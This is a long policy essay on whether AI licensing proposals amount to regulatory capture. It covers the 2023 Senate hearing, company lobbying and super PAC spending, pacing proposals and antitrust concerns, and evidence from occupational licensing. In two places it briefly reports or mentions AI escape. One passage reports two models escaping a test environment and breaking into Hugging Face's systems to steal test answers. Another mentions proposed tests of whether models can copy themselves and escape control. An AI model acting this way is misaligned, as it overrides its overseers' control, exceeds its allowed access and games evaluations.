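|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, or choosing what to disclose | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
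| Influence over the media | 7 |

Little of this resembles Stigler's account, in which industries trade votes and money for protection. Four interviewees thought donations and gifts were currently important. The emphasis on information is closer to Laffont and Tirole's account, and several examples involve the kind of deference Kwak describes. One interviewee said elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO."

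Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed its effects on competition, and two of them doubted those effects. One said that AI companies weren't yet seeking protection through regulation because they hadn't managed to commercialize their products, which is no longer true of the leading developers. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. That reasoning applies to companies trying to match the most capable models, but not to a company like Larkspur if the law also requires a license for less capable models.

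The sample was small and not random, and the counts record which channels interviewees thought important, not how much any channel changed policy. Showing people a list may also have prompted some of their answers. At the time of the interviews, the United States had no general-purpose AI rules to enforce and no licensing agency for companies to influence. Most interviewees didn't think that companies had captured US policy. Their evidence couldn't have shown capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it concerns what companies were doing and not whether a rule had moved away from the public interest.

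A larger body of evidence has the same gap. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in news articles around major international AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is a reasonable source on what companies attempt in public, but it is much less likely to reveal private meetings or what officials would have decided without them.

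## What was argued in 2023 when AI companies asked to be licensed?

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a US Senate subcommittee to license the developers of the most capable AI models. Through the rest of the year, critics argued that nobody could enforce such a license and that it would mainly protect the companies asking for it.

### The Senate hearing

Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency that would license any work above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Before release, models would have to pass set tests, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and independent experts would audit them. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman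 asked more loosely for "licensing or registration requirements." This wording would have allowed a much weaker law, since registration carries no power to refuse.

When Senator John Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to recommend people. That was a natural answer, but a company that suggests its own regulators is well placed for the kind of cultural capture James Kwak describes.

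Altman said the regulatory burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and he warned against rules that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Startups, independent researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to separate the two groups, but that a list of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate. When pressed for examples, he named helping to create new biological agents and influencing people's behavior or beliefs. The second capability could have covered far smaller models than he seemed to intend, since another witness had just told the senators about research in which opinionated chatbots changed users' views. But Altman was answering off the cuff and had asked to send a considered list later.

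That other witness was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry. He also wanted a license, modeled partly on drug approval. A developer would have to argue that its product's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would review the argument. Marcus worried mainly about products that reach 100 million people without outside review, and less about releases to one million or ten million. A license that applied only at that scale would let Larkspur sell to its first customers without one.

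But Marcus didn't apply this consistently. He wanted an outside agency to check the security of tools like AutoGPT before their release. AutoGPT was an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but "we just keep out the little players."

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections or hiring, and not the underlying technology. She didn't think the country needed a new agency, because existing regulators could act sooner, but she accepted that some AI tools might need a license. Senator Chris Coons objected that the existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, and she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

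Booker found it "terrifying" how few companies already controlled so much of people's lives. Altman replied that only a few could afford to build the most advanced models. He said this had dangers but also benefits, because fewer developers are easier to oversee, and that there should still be enough of them to give customers a choice. His point about oversight is reasonable, but it should worry Larkspur, because an agency that finds five developers easier to oversee than fifty has its own reason to refuse newcomers, even if no company lobbies it.

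Altman also said that AI was spreading opportunity widely, because many new companies were building products on OpenAI's models. Those companies are OpenAI's customers, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could compete with it in building models.

The two senators leading the hearing also had doubts. Josh Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the federal agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade. Richard Blumenthal warned that rules can help big companies get bigger. He added that the companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked scientific expertise.

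### The proposals that followed

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, endorsed licensing later in May for highly capable models and the data centers that run them. Google disagreed, telling the Commerce Department in June that it would rather have existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. By 2025, Altman had turned against licensing too.

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, as well as academics and think tank researchers, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper supported licensing only for the riskiest work. It conceded much of the critics' case, acknowledging that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that got licenses and that officials who depend on those companies for expertise could come to favor them. It recommended subsidies for small developers, powers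 to stop abuses of market dominance, and regular rotation of officials between posts. It also recommended that governments consult academics and civil society groups before adopting any of its proposals.

In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, under which an independent body would issue licenses. Hawley had objected to an agency in May but now supported one, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff and a right for people to sue as well. The framework listed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as an example of what it would cover, although Altman had told the Senate that existing models didn't need a license.

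### Could an unenforceable license still shut companies out?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the fullest case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that malicious developers would train models without a license. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive every year as training got cheaper.

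Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a license for only the largest training runs might be easier to enforce, but thought it would help for a few years at most. Training costs had been falling quickly. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of mid-2023, took 60 days to train on 384 specialized chips. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost at under $1 million, but the hourly prices they quoted imply between $0.8 million and $2.3 million.

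They argued in the same essay that licensing would concentrate the market, because only a handful of companies could build the best models. One reply is that the two complaints can hardly both be true, because a license that anyone can ignore wouldn't stop competitors from building models.

But a license requirement can stop law-abiding companies without stopping developers who ignore it. Suppose that twenty groups want to build a model that needs a license. Fifteen are ordinary companies like Larkspur, whose investors and customers would notice if the license were missing. They obey the law, and ten of them give up because of the cost. The other five are criminals or foreign developers who ignore the law. The market loses ten competitors, while the five groups that worried the government most keep building. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, a blog post from the time, makes a similar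 point about foreign companies, which could ignore American rules while their American rivals paid to comply.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that the license would be useless. A law-abiding company can release a dangerous model by mistake, and *Frontier AI Regulation* stresses that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Licensing could catch such mistakes even if every criminal ignored it. At the hearing, Altman also noted that few companies make the necessary chips and that the United States has power over them, which would make the largest training runs hard to hide.

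A delay of a few years would still be useful because governments could use the time to prepare, for example by getting companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, though how useful depends on whether they would do so. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about abilities that have already become cheap. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepted that if millions of people could afford to build models with these abilities, governments might do better to regulate how people use them.

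At a conference in September 2023, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" (Fortune, 2023). Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, replied that startups have often won in regulated markets. Uber challenged taxi licensing while Gurley sat on its board, Airbnb zoning laws, and Tesla the state laws that protect car dealers.

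These examples show that a license doesn't always keep newcomers out, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because nobody hears about the companies that gave up. Uber also had the advantage of dealing with many local authorities, so it could start service in one city while it argued with another. A single national agency could stop Larkspur everywhere at once.

### Would a high threshold protect small developers?

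Supporters of licensing responded to the worry about startups by arguing that most would never deal with the agency if the law applied only to the few largest models.

Critics doubted that the threshold would stay high, and their doubts had some support in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper warns in an appendix of "regulatory creep," in which regulators may define dangerous capabilities more and more broadly. It suggests that legislators could limit this by specifying in the law what a regulator must consider, such as how severe a risk is.

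That would restrain an overeager official, but a threshold can also fall because algorithms improve. Suppose an authority wants to catch every model that can help design a pathogen, and the computation needed to train one halves each year. The authority then has to halve its compute threshold each year. After seven years the threshold is less than 1 percent of its original level, and Larkspur could need a license without having changed its plans.

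A fixed capability threshold has the same problem. Open-weight models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so a law requiring a license for every model at least as capable as GPT-4 would now cover many projects that nobody in 2023 would have called frontier.

Creep is sometimes justified, though. If Larkspur's model can help someone design a pathogen, the company's small size doesn't make the model any safer. A high threshold protects small developers only as long as they can't build anything dangerous, and it is harder to decide what to do once they can.

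### Are fewer developers safer?

Kapoor and Narayanan challenged Altman's remark that a few developers are easier to watch, arguing that concentration creates dangers of its own. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it misjudges may be turned down everywhere. They thought a varied group of companies, academics and nonprofits would be better at finding and fixing problems.

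In October 2023, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organized a joint statement rejecting the view that tight private control of models is the only way to prevent large-scale harm. The statement said that openness lets outsiders study models and new companies enter the market, but acknowledged that people can misuse open models.

These are good reasons to want several developers, but they don't settle whether the most dangerous models should be open. Having more developers makes it less likely that one flaw will spread through thousands of apps, but not that a model will help a terrorist. Openness doesn't guarantee variety either. In the spring of 2023, most open-source language model projects were building on a single model, Meta's LLaMA.

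### Were the companies looking for a moat?

That observation about LLaMA comes from the document that critics cited most often as evidence of a motive. Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023) published the document, a leaked memo by a Google employee, on May 4, twelve days before the hearing. Fortune (2023) identified the employee as the senior engineer Luke Sernau. He argued that open-source developers were doing things for $100 that Google struggled to do for $10 million, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He expected open models to overtake OpenAI's unless the company changed course. So far, they haven't overtaken them.

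Critics suspected that AI companies with no natural barrier against competitors were asking the government to create one through licensing. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* draws this connection between the memo and Altman's testimony but does not question his intentions.

The memo is weak evidence for that. It was one engineer's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it. It came from Google, which later argued against a new AI regulator, while OpenAI made the request for a license. Sernau wanted Google to work with open-source developers and publish some of its smaller models, and he didn't recommend regulation. The memo does show that someone inside a large developer saw open models as a serious commercial threat, which gives such companies a reason to welcome a license, but not that any of them acted for that reason.

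In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were spreading fear of human extinction. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. But Gary Marcus was just as worried as Sam Altman and had no frontier model to protect, so the companies can't have invented the fear, even if they profited from it.

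The critics had interests too. Gurley's firm invests in startups. Sernau called Meta the "one clear winner" from the spread of open models, because it could put outsiders' improvements to LLaMA into its own products for free. As with Yandle's bootleggers, these interests don't show who was right. Marcus, who sat beside Altman at the hearing, told the senators that Altman's fears were plainly sincere, and Marcus may well have been correct.

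## Do the AI companies' own actions fit the capture charge?

Marcus's impression that Altman was sincere can't settle whether AI companies want licensing in order to keep out competitors. Their actions since 2023 are better evidence. We would expect a company that wants to keep out competitors to support binding rules and resist exemptions for small developers, and one that wants weak rules to oppose binding ones.

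A company that truly fears its own technology would support binding rules too, so support alone doesn't show that a company wants to keep out competitors. Better evidence is whether it accepts rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals. A company that fears its technology should accept such rules, but they would make no sense for one trying to keep out competitors.

### Resistance to binding rules, 2022 to 2025

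OpenAI was already lobbying for lighter rules in Europe when Altman proposed AI licensing to the Senate. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought heavier duties under the AI Act. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, though he soon took this back.

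Small developers resisted the act as well. In late 2023, the French startup Mistral and the German startup Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding duties for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments pushed for self-regulation instead. The startups and the large companies were mostly on the same side, as one would expect if the whole industry wanted weak rules. If the large companies had seen the act as protection from smaller rivals, the two groups should have been on opposite sides.

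California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, provided another test. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for yearly outside audits. It didn't require a license, since developers wouldn't have needed permission to release a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did many startup investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for amendments that would weaken the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. After getting some of the amendments it wanted, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who ran the developer xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

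SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so no large company could have used it against Larkspur. But it might have hurt Meta, whose open-weight models were among OpenAI's main competitors, because developers would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models didn't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill anyway, which counts against the moat theory, at least for OpenAI in 2024.

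By May 2025, OpenAI was openly resisting regulation. Sam Altman told a Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, Tech Policy Press reported. Asked by a senator whether a federal agency should set standards, he said he didn't think the industry needed it. In March, OpenAI had also asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. These positions fit a company that wants weak rules, and they are hard to reconcile with a plan to use licensing as protection from competitors.

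The policies companies ask for also seem to depend on what they would get otherwise. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had bet heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach. When his administration proposed to vet models in June 2026, some in the industry began to miss Biden-era regulation.

### Money on both sides

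Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who favor regulation.

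Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) presents the Intercept's October review of campaign finance records, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the results. The two AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 percent of it for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

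Spending on this scale is much better evidence of what donors want than of what they got. Other factors could explain Bores's defeat, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost.

Stan describes OpenAI as a backer of Leading the Future, while The Intercept attributes much of the group's money to an OpenAI executive and to investors in the company. Brockman's donations are stronger evidence of his own aims than of what OpenAI had decided to pursue. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so its opposition to state rules fits the cost claim, which implies that Larkspur's backers would oppose such rules.

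Ordinary lobbying is harder to interpret. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company. But that total doesn't separate AI from the other subjects Meta lobbies on, such as privacy and child safety.

The companies' political spending doesn't suggest an industry united behind licensing. Leading the Future's donors fit the theory that companies want weak rules. Anthropic funds the other side, which is consistent with either wanting to keep out competitors or sincerely fearing AI's risks.

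### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about AI's dangers.

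Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law the company had supported, exempted developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense.

The point about SB 53 is strong, since a company trying to keep out competitors shouldn't want its smaller rivals exempted. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want thousands of startups to build on its models without wanting any of them to train a competing model.

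Anthropic's later proposals went well beyond transparency. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three risks worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would be a license if developers had to wait for a favorable decision, and a little milder if they could go ahead unless the government objected.

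Amodei said he hadn't asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, which had proved very good at finding ways to attack computer systems, had removed that doubt.

This is plausible, but Anthropic's commercial position had also changed. That September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its support for strict rules grew as both the evidence of danger and the lead it had to protect were growing, so the timing fits fear and self-interest about equally well.

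Sacks repeated the charge in August, saying Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because an industry can thrive with very few companies in it.

By October, a bill that Sacks said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but complained that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The threshold he objected to is about a hundredth of the computation behind the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns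 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

This part of his case deserves the most attention. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would request a compute threshold far below the frontier, and the contrast with SB 53's revenue exemption is awkward for Anthropic. But people who worry about catastrophe have their own reason to set the threshold low, since smaller models may become dangerous too and users can strip the safeguards from those they download. Sacks may also give that reason too little weight, since he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI was "becoming a panic."

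### Asking to be slowed down

Other developers proposed regulation again in 2026 but disagreed about its form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three proposals in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the day it opened. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body overseen by the government. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling. Altman proposed a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

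Leland's warning about industries that set their own standards applies most directly to Hassabis's design. That design could lead to weak rules while reviews are voluntary, and then to a barrier to entry if reviews become compulsory. The same companies would pay for the reviewers in both cases.

The same month, Nvidia organized a public letter supporting open-weight models, and some leading developers signed it late or not at all. Open-weight models are free alternatives to the developers' own products, so a developer trying to keep out competitors, as the capture charge alleges, would have reason not to sign. So would a developer worried that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run them.

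In a different statement in July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, to steal the answers to a test.

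The signers included researchers and safety staff at companies that compete fiercely, which makes a shared commercial plot less likely. Many presumably own stock in their employers, so they have a financial interest. But it would be odd for so many technical staff to invent the same fear, particularly just after models had done something alarming.

In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement including China. Altman agreed within hours. At the end of the month, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

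On November 30, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), its main ideas are mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

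Sacks answered that the costs of Amodei's plan were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses use. He is partly right, because an audit or a resident evaluator costs Larkspur about as much as it costs Brightwater. These provisions would therefore raise *C* in the entry condition and could stop Larkspur from going ahead.

The 60-to-90-day wait would mainly restrict the leading companies, because they use their newest models to build better ones far more than anyone else does. If Larkspur has forty employees and trains one model every two years, a three-month wait would hardly affect it, while Brightwater might lose a large part of its advantage. OpenAI's limits would likewise affect the most capable models first, so a company trying to keep out competitors would be unlikely to choose either policy.

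Anthropic has also accepted some burdens that its competitors don't share. It committed to resident evaluators without waiting for a law, and Amodei says it delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than any essay, though not conclusive. Amodei also says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that other companies become interested in these practices once they start losing candidates over them. The delay is therefore partly a way to build Anthropic's reputation.

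### The antitrust waiver

Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate their pace created a potential conflict with antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could be one. Felstead (2026) had raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Amodei wrote in his September essay that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but Congress had not enacted any exemption when the essay appeared.

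Within days, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency enforces antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He called this his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the headline of a Law360 article that describes the exemption as broad. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*.

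Ferguson had a good reason to be wary of the combination. Suppose that five large developers agree to release one new model a year instead of two. They save on training, and their customers pay the same price for older technology. Without a licensing law, Larkspur can release a better model and take their customers. If Larkspur needs a license that it can't afford, the pact is much safer for the five.

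Someone who sincerely feared AI would also want both a waiver and binding rules, because a slowdown that binds only the five most careful companies achieves little if a reckless sixth overtakes them. The request is therefore a reason for officials to examine the terms closely, but it doesn't show which motive is behind it.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance. Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that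 asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

The complaint contains no internal documents and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. It could succeed without disproving them, since an agreement can be illegal whatever its motive. It adds little evidence for the capture charge because everything in it was already public. The alleged conspiracy also began with a published essay, which would be unusual if the companies were trying to hide it.

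Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A critic can read this as an admission that the leaders would keep their places. But it also explains why companies need an agreement, since any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Guidance from regulators might separate legitimate safety talks from collusion with less risk than an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether safety cooperation requires such clearer guidance or already fits within existing law.

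### Which motive fits best, and how much it matters

The companies haven't behaved alike, so no single motive fits them all. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 suggests that it wanted weaker rules. OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits a pattern of publicly calling for regulation while resisting the laws legislators actually wrote, at first in private and then openly. It may have taken its 2026 position because it was truly alarmed after its own models attacked Hugging Face, or because it expected some regulation anyway. It is too early to tell, because Congress hasn't yet voted on a binding bill that OpenAI would have to support or oppose.

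Anthropic's conduct fits a mixture of fear and self-interest better than either alone. It is the best candidate for the moat theory because it has supported increasingly strict rules, but it has also supported exemptions for small developers and limits that would slow down the leaders, which self-interest doesn't easily explain. At the same time, it can easily afford the tests it recommends, and even a company motivated by fear could find that convenient.

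Legislators don't have to settle this. If a license requires a $10 million test, Larkspur pays the same amount whether Brightwater's chief executive lobbied for the test out of greed or out of concern about pandemics, and the test can catch a dangerous model either way.

Knowing a company's motives still helps officials decide what to check, but a sincere company may need as much checking as a cynical one, because its engineers will naturally recommend the tests they already run.

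## What has occupational licensing done to entry, prices and quality?

The best-measured evidence on what licenses do comes from occupational licensing, which governs who may practice a trade. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) used a national survey to estimate that 29 percent of American employees hold a license and that license holders earn about 18 percent more. A newer government survey puts the share nearer one in five. That is probably too low, since about a sixth of the lawyers surveyed didn't report having a license, though every state requires one. The Cato Institute's *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* covers 44 countries and finds that the typical one licenses roughly a quarter of its workers.

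Kleiner and Krueger also found that voluntary government certification is associated with a much smaller increase in pay than licensing. This suggests that licensing raises pay partly by keeping people out, although certified and licensed workers may differ in other ways.

### Fewer workers, higher wages

Licensed workers are older and better educated than other workers, so they would probably earn more even without licenses. To avoid this problem, Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared the same occupation in states that license it and states that don't. Opticians, for example, need a license in Texas but not in Louisiana. State economies also differ, so Kleiner and Soltas checked whether an occupation was unusually small or well paid in a state compared with that state's other occupations.

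One study estimated that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 percent and weekly hours by 3 percent, and cuts the number of people working in it by 29 percent. The employment figure is the least certain of the three. The estimated drop was about 25 percent in some checks, and only 8 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, in a comparison of closely related occupations within a state.

Licensing reduced employment mainly among newcomers. The number of workers aged 25 or younger fell by 48 percent. Employment also fell by about half among the kinds of people who change occupation most often, but hardly at all among those who change least. We would expect this from an upfront cost, which deters people who aren't sure they will stay in the occupation long enough to earn it back.

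Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared counties on either side of a state border where one state licenses an occupation and the other doesn't. Such counties should have similar economies. They found that licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 27 percent, versus 17 percent when they compared whole states. But if an optician avoids a license by working across the state line, one county loses a worker and the other gains one, so the gap widens even though nobody has left the occupation. The survey they used also covered border counties in only 17 states and districts.

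Neither study can rule out that states license occupations for reasons connected with how many people work in them, and Kleiner and Soltas admit they don't fully understand why states differ. Still, two methods with different weaknesses both showed a sizable drop, so licensing very probably reduces entry.

### Who gains and who loses

Kleiner and Soltas also asked whether the benefits of licensing make up for the lost workers. Customers seem to value the extra training. If a license adds $10 to the price of a service, they value the service about $8 more, which leaves them about $2 worse off. Higher wages cover only about 60 percent of what the required training costs workers. Overall, licensing destroys about 12 percent of the value that workers and customers get from the occupation, and workers bear 70 percent of the loss.

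Workers often campaign for licensing, in part because lawmakers often exempt people who already practice the trade from the new requirements. These people get the higher wages without paying for the training. An AI license that exempted models already on sale would help established developers in the same way.

The 12 percent figure applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't, where the case for licensing is probably weakest. Every state licenses doctors, for example, so there is no unlicensed state to compare. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated from their data to occupations that every state licenses, they found that licensing probably does more good than harm. Even as an extrapolation, this is a good reason not to apply their main result to licensing in general.

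### Do customers get better service?

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied more than a million requests on a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. Workers could upload proof of a license, and the site displayed a badge once it had checked the proof, typically about six days later. The badge didn't change whether a worker was licensed, so any change in hiring when it appeared would show how much customers cared about seeing it. The badge had no detectable effect on hiring, while a worker's first review clearly increased it.

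In a separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired such workers, fewer than 1 percent put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone, perhaps because they assumed that the law had already removed the bad workers. To test whether it had, Farronato and colleagues compared states with stricter and looser requirements for the same occupation. Where the rules were stricter, customers received about 2 percent fewer quotes and paid about 3 percent more, but were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the site again. These estimates are for a difference in strictness about as large as that between Oregon's rules for pest control (two exams and $206 in fees) and Rhode Island's for plumbers (two exams, $737 in fees and five years of experience).

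Research on another home-services platform also found that licensing reduced supply. After New Jersey began requiring pool contractors to be licensed, they became harder to find there than in other states, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023).

*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) tests whether licensing improves quality by comparing drivers around the border between New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston before and after the city loosened its rules. Uber's app sends a nearby driver, so passengers don't choose between licensed and unlicensed drivers, and the two groups should get similar trips. The study found no consistent evidence that licensing helped passengers. In Houston, drivers who joined after the change differed in age and experience from the earlier licensed drivers, but their ratings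 and driving behavior were indistinguishable.

Customer ratings are an incomplete measure of quality. Farronato and colleagues point out that a homeowner may not learn that a roofer ignored basic safety measures until it is too late to write a review, and that their data might not reveal very rare but costly mistakes. The Uber study is better in this respect because, according to CLEAR's *Research*, it also measured driving electronically. But careful driving is only a proxy for avoiding the serious crashes that a license is supposed to prevent.

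Loosening the rules can also improve care by making it easier to get. In *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, Oh and Kleiner found that the share of people with a personal doctor or other regular provider rose by 6 percentage points when states began to accept doctors' licenses from other states. Those doctors already had a license somewhere, so this is evidence against requiring a second license, but little evidence about whether to require the first.

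### When a license saved lives

The strongest evidence in favor of licensing comes from midwifery. In the early twentieth century, the United States had about 700 maternal deaths for every 100,000 live births. States began to license midwives at different times, and *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared the change in maternal deaths in states that adopted a law with the change elsewhere. It found that licensing reduced these deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or about 50 per 100,000 births at the death rate of the time.

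The effect on midwives' own patients must have been larger, because doctors delivered many of the babies. If midwives attended a third of births, and those births were otherwise as dangerous as the rest, deaths among their patients fell by more than a fifth. A drop that large is plausible because infections after childbirth caused 38 percent of maternal deaths in the period studied, and clean hands prevent many such infections.

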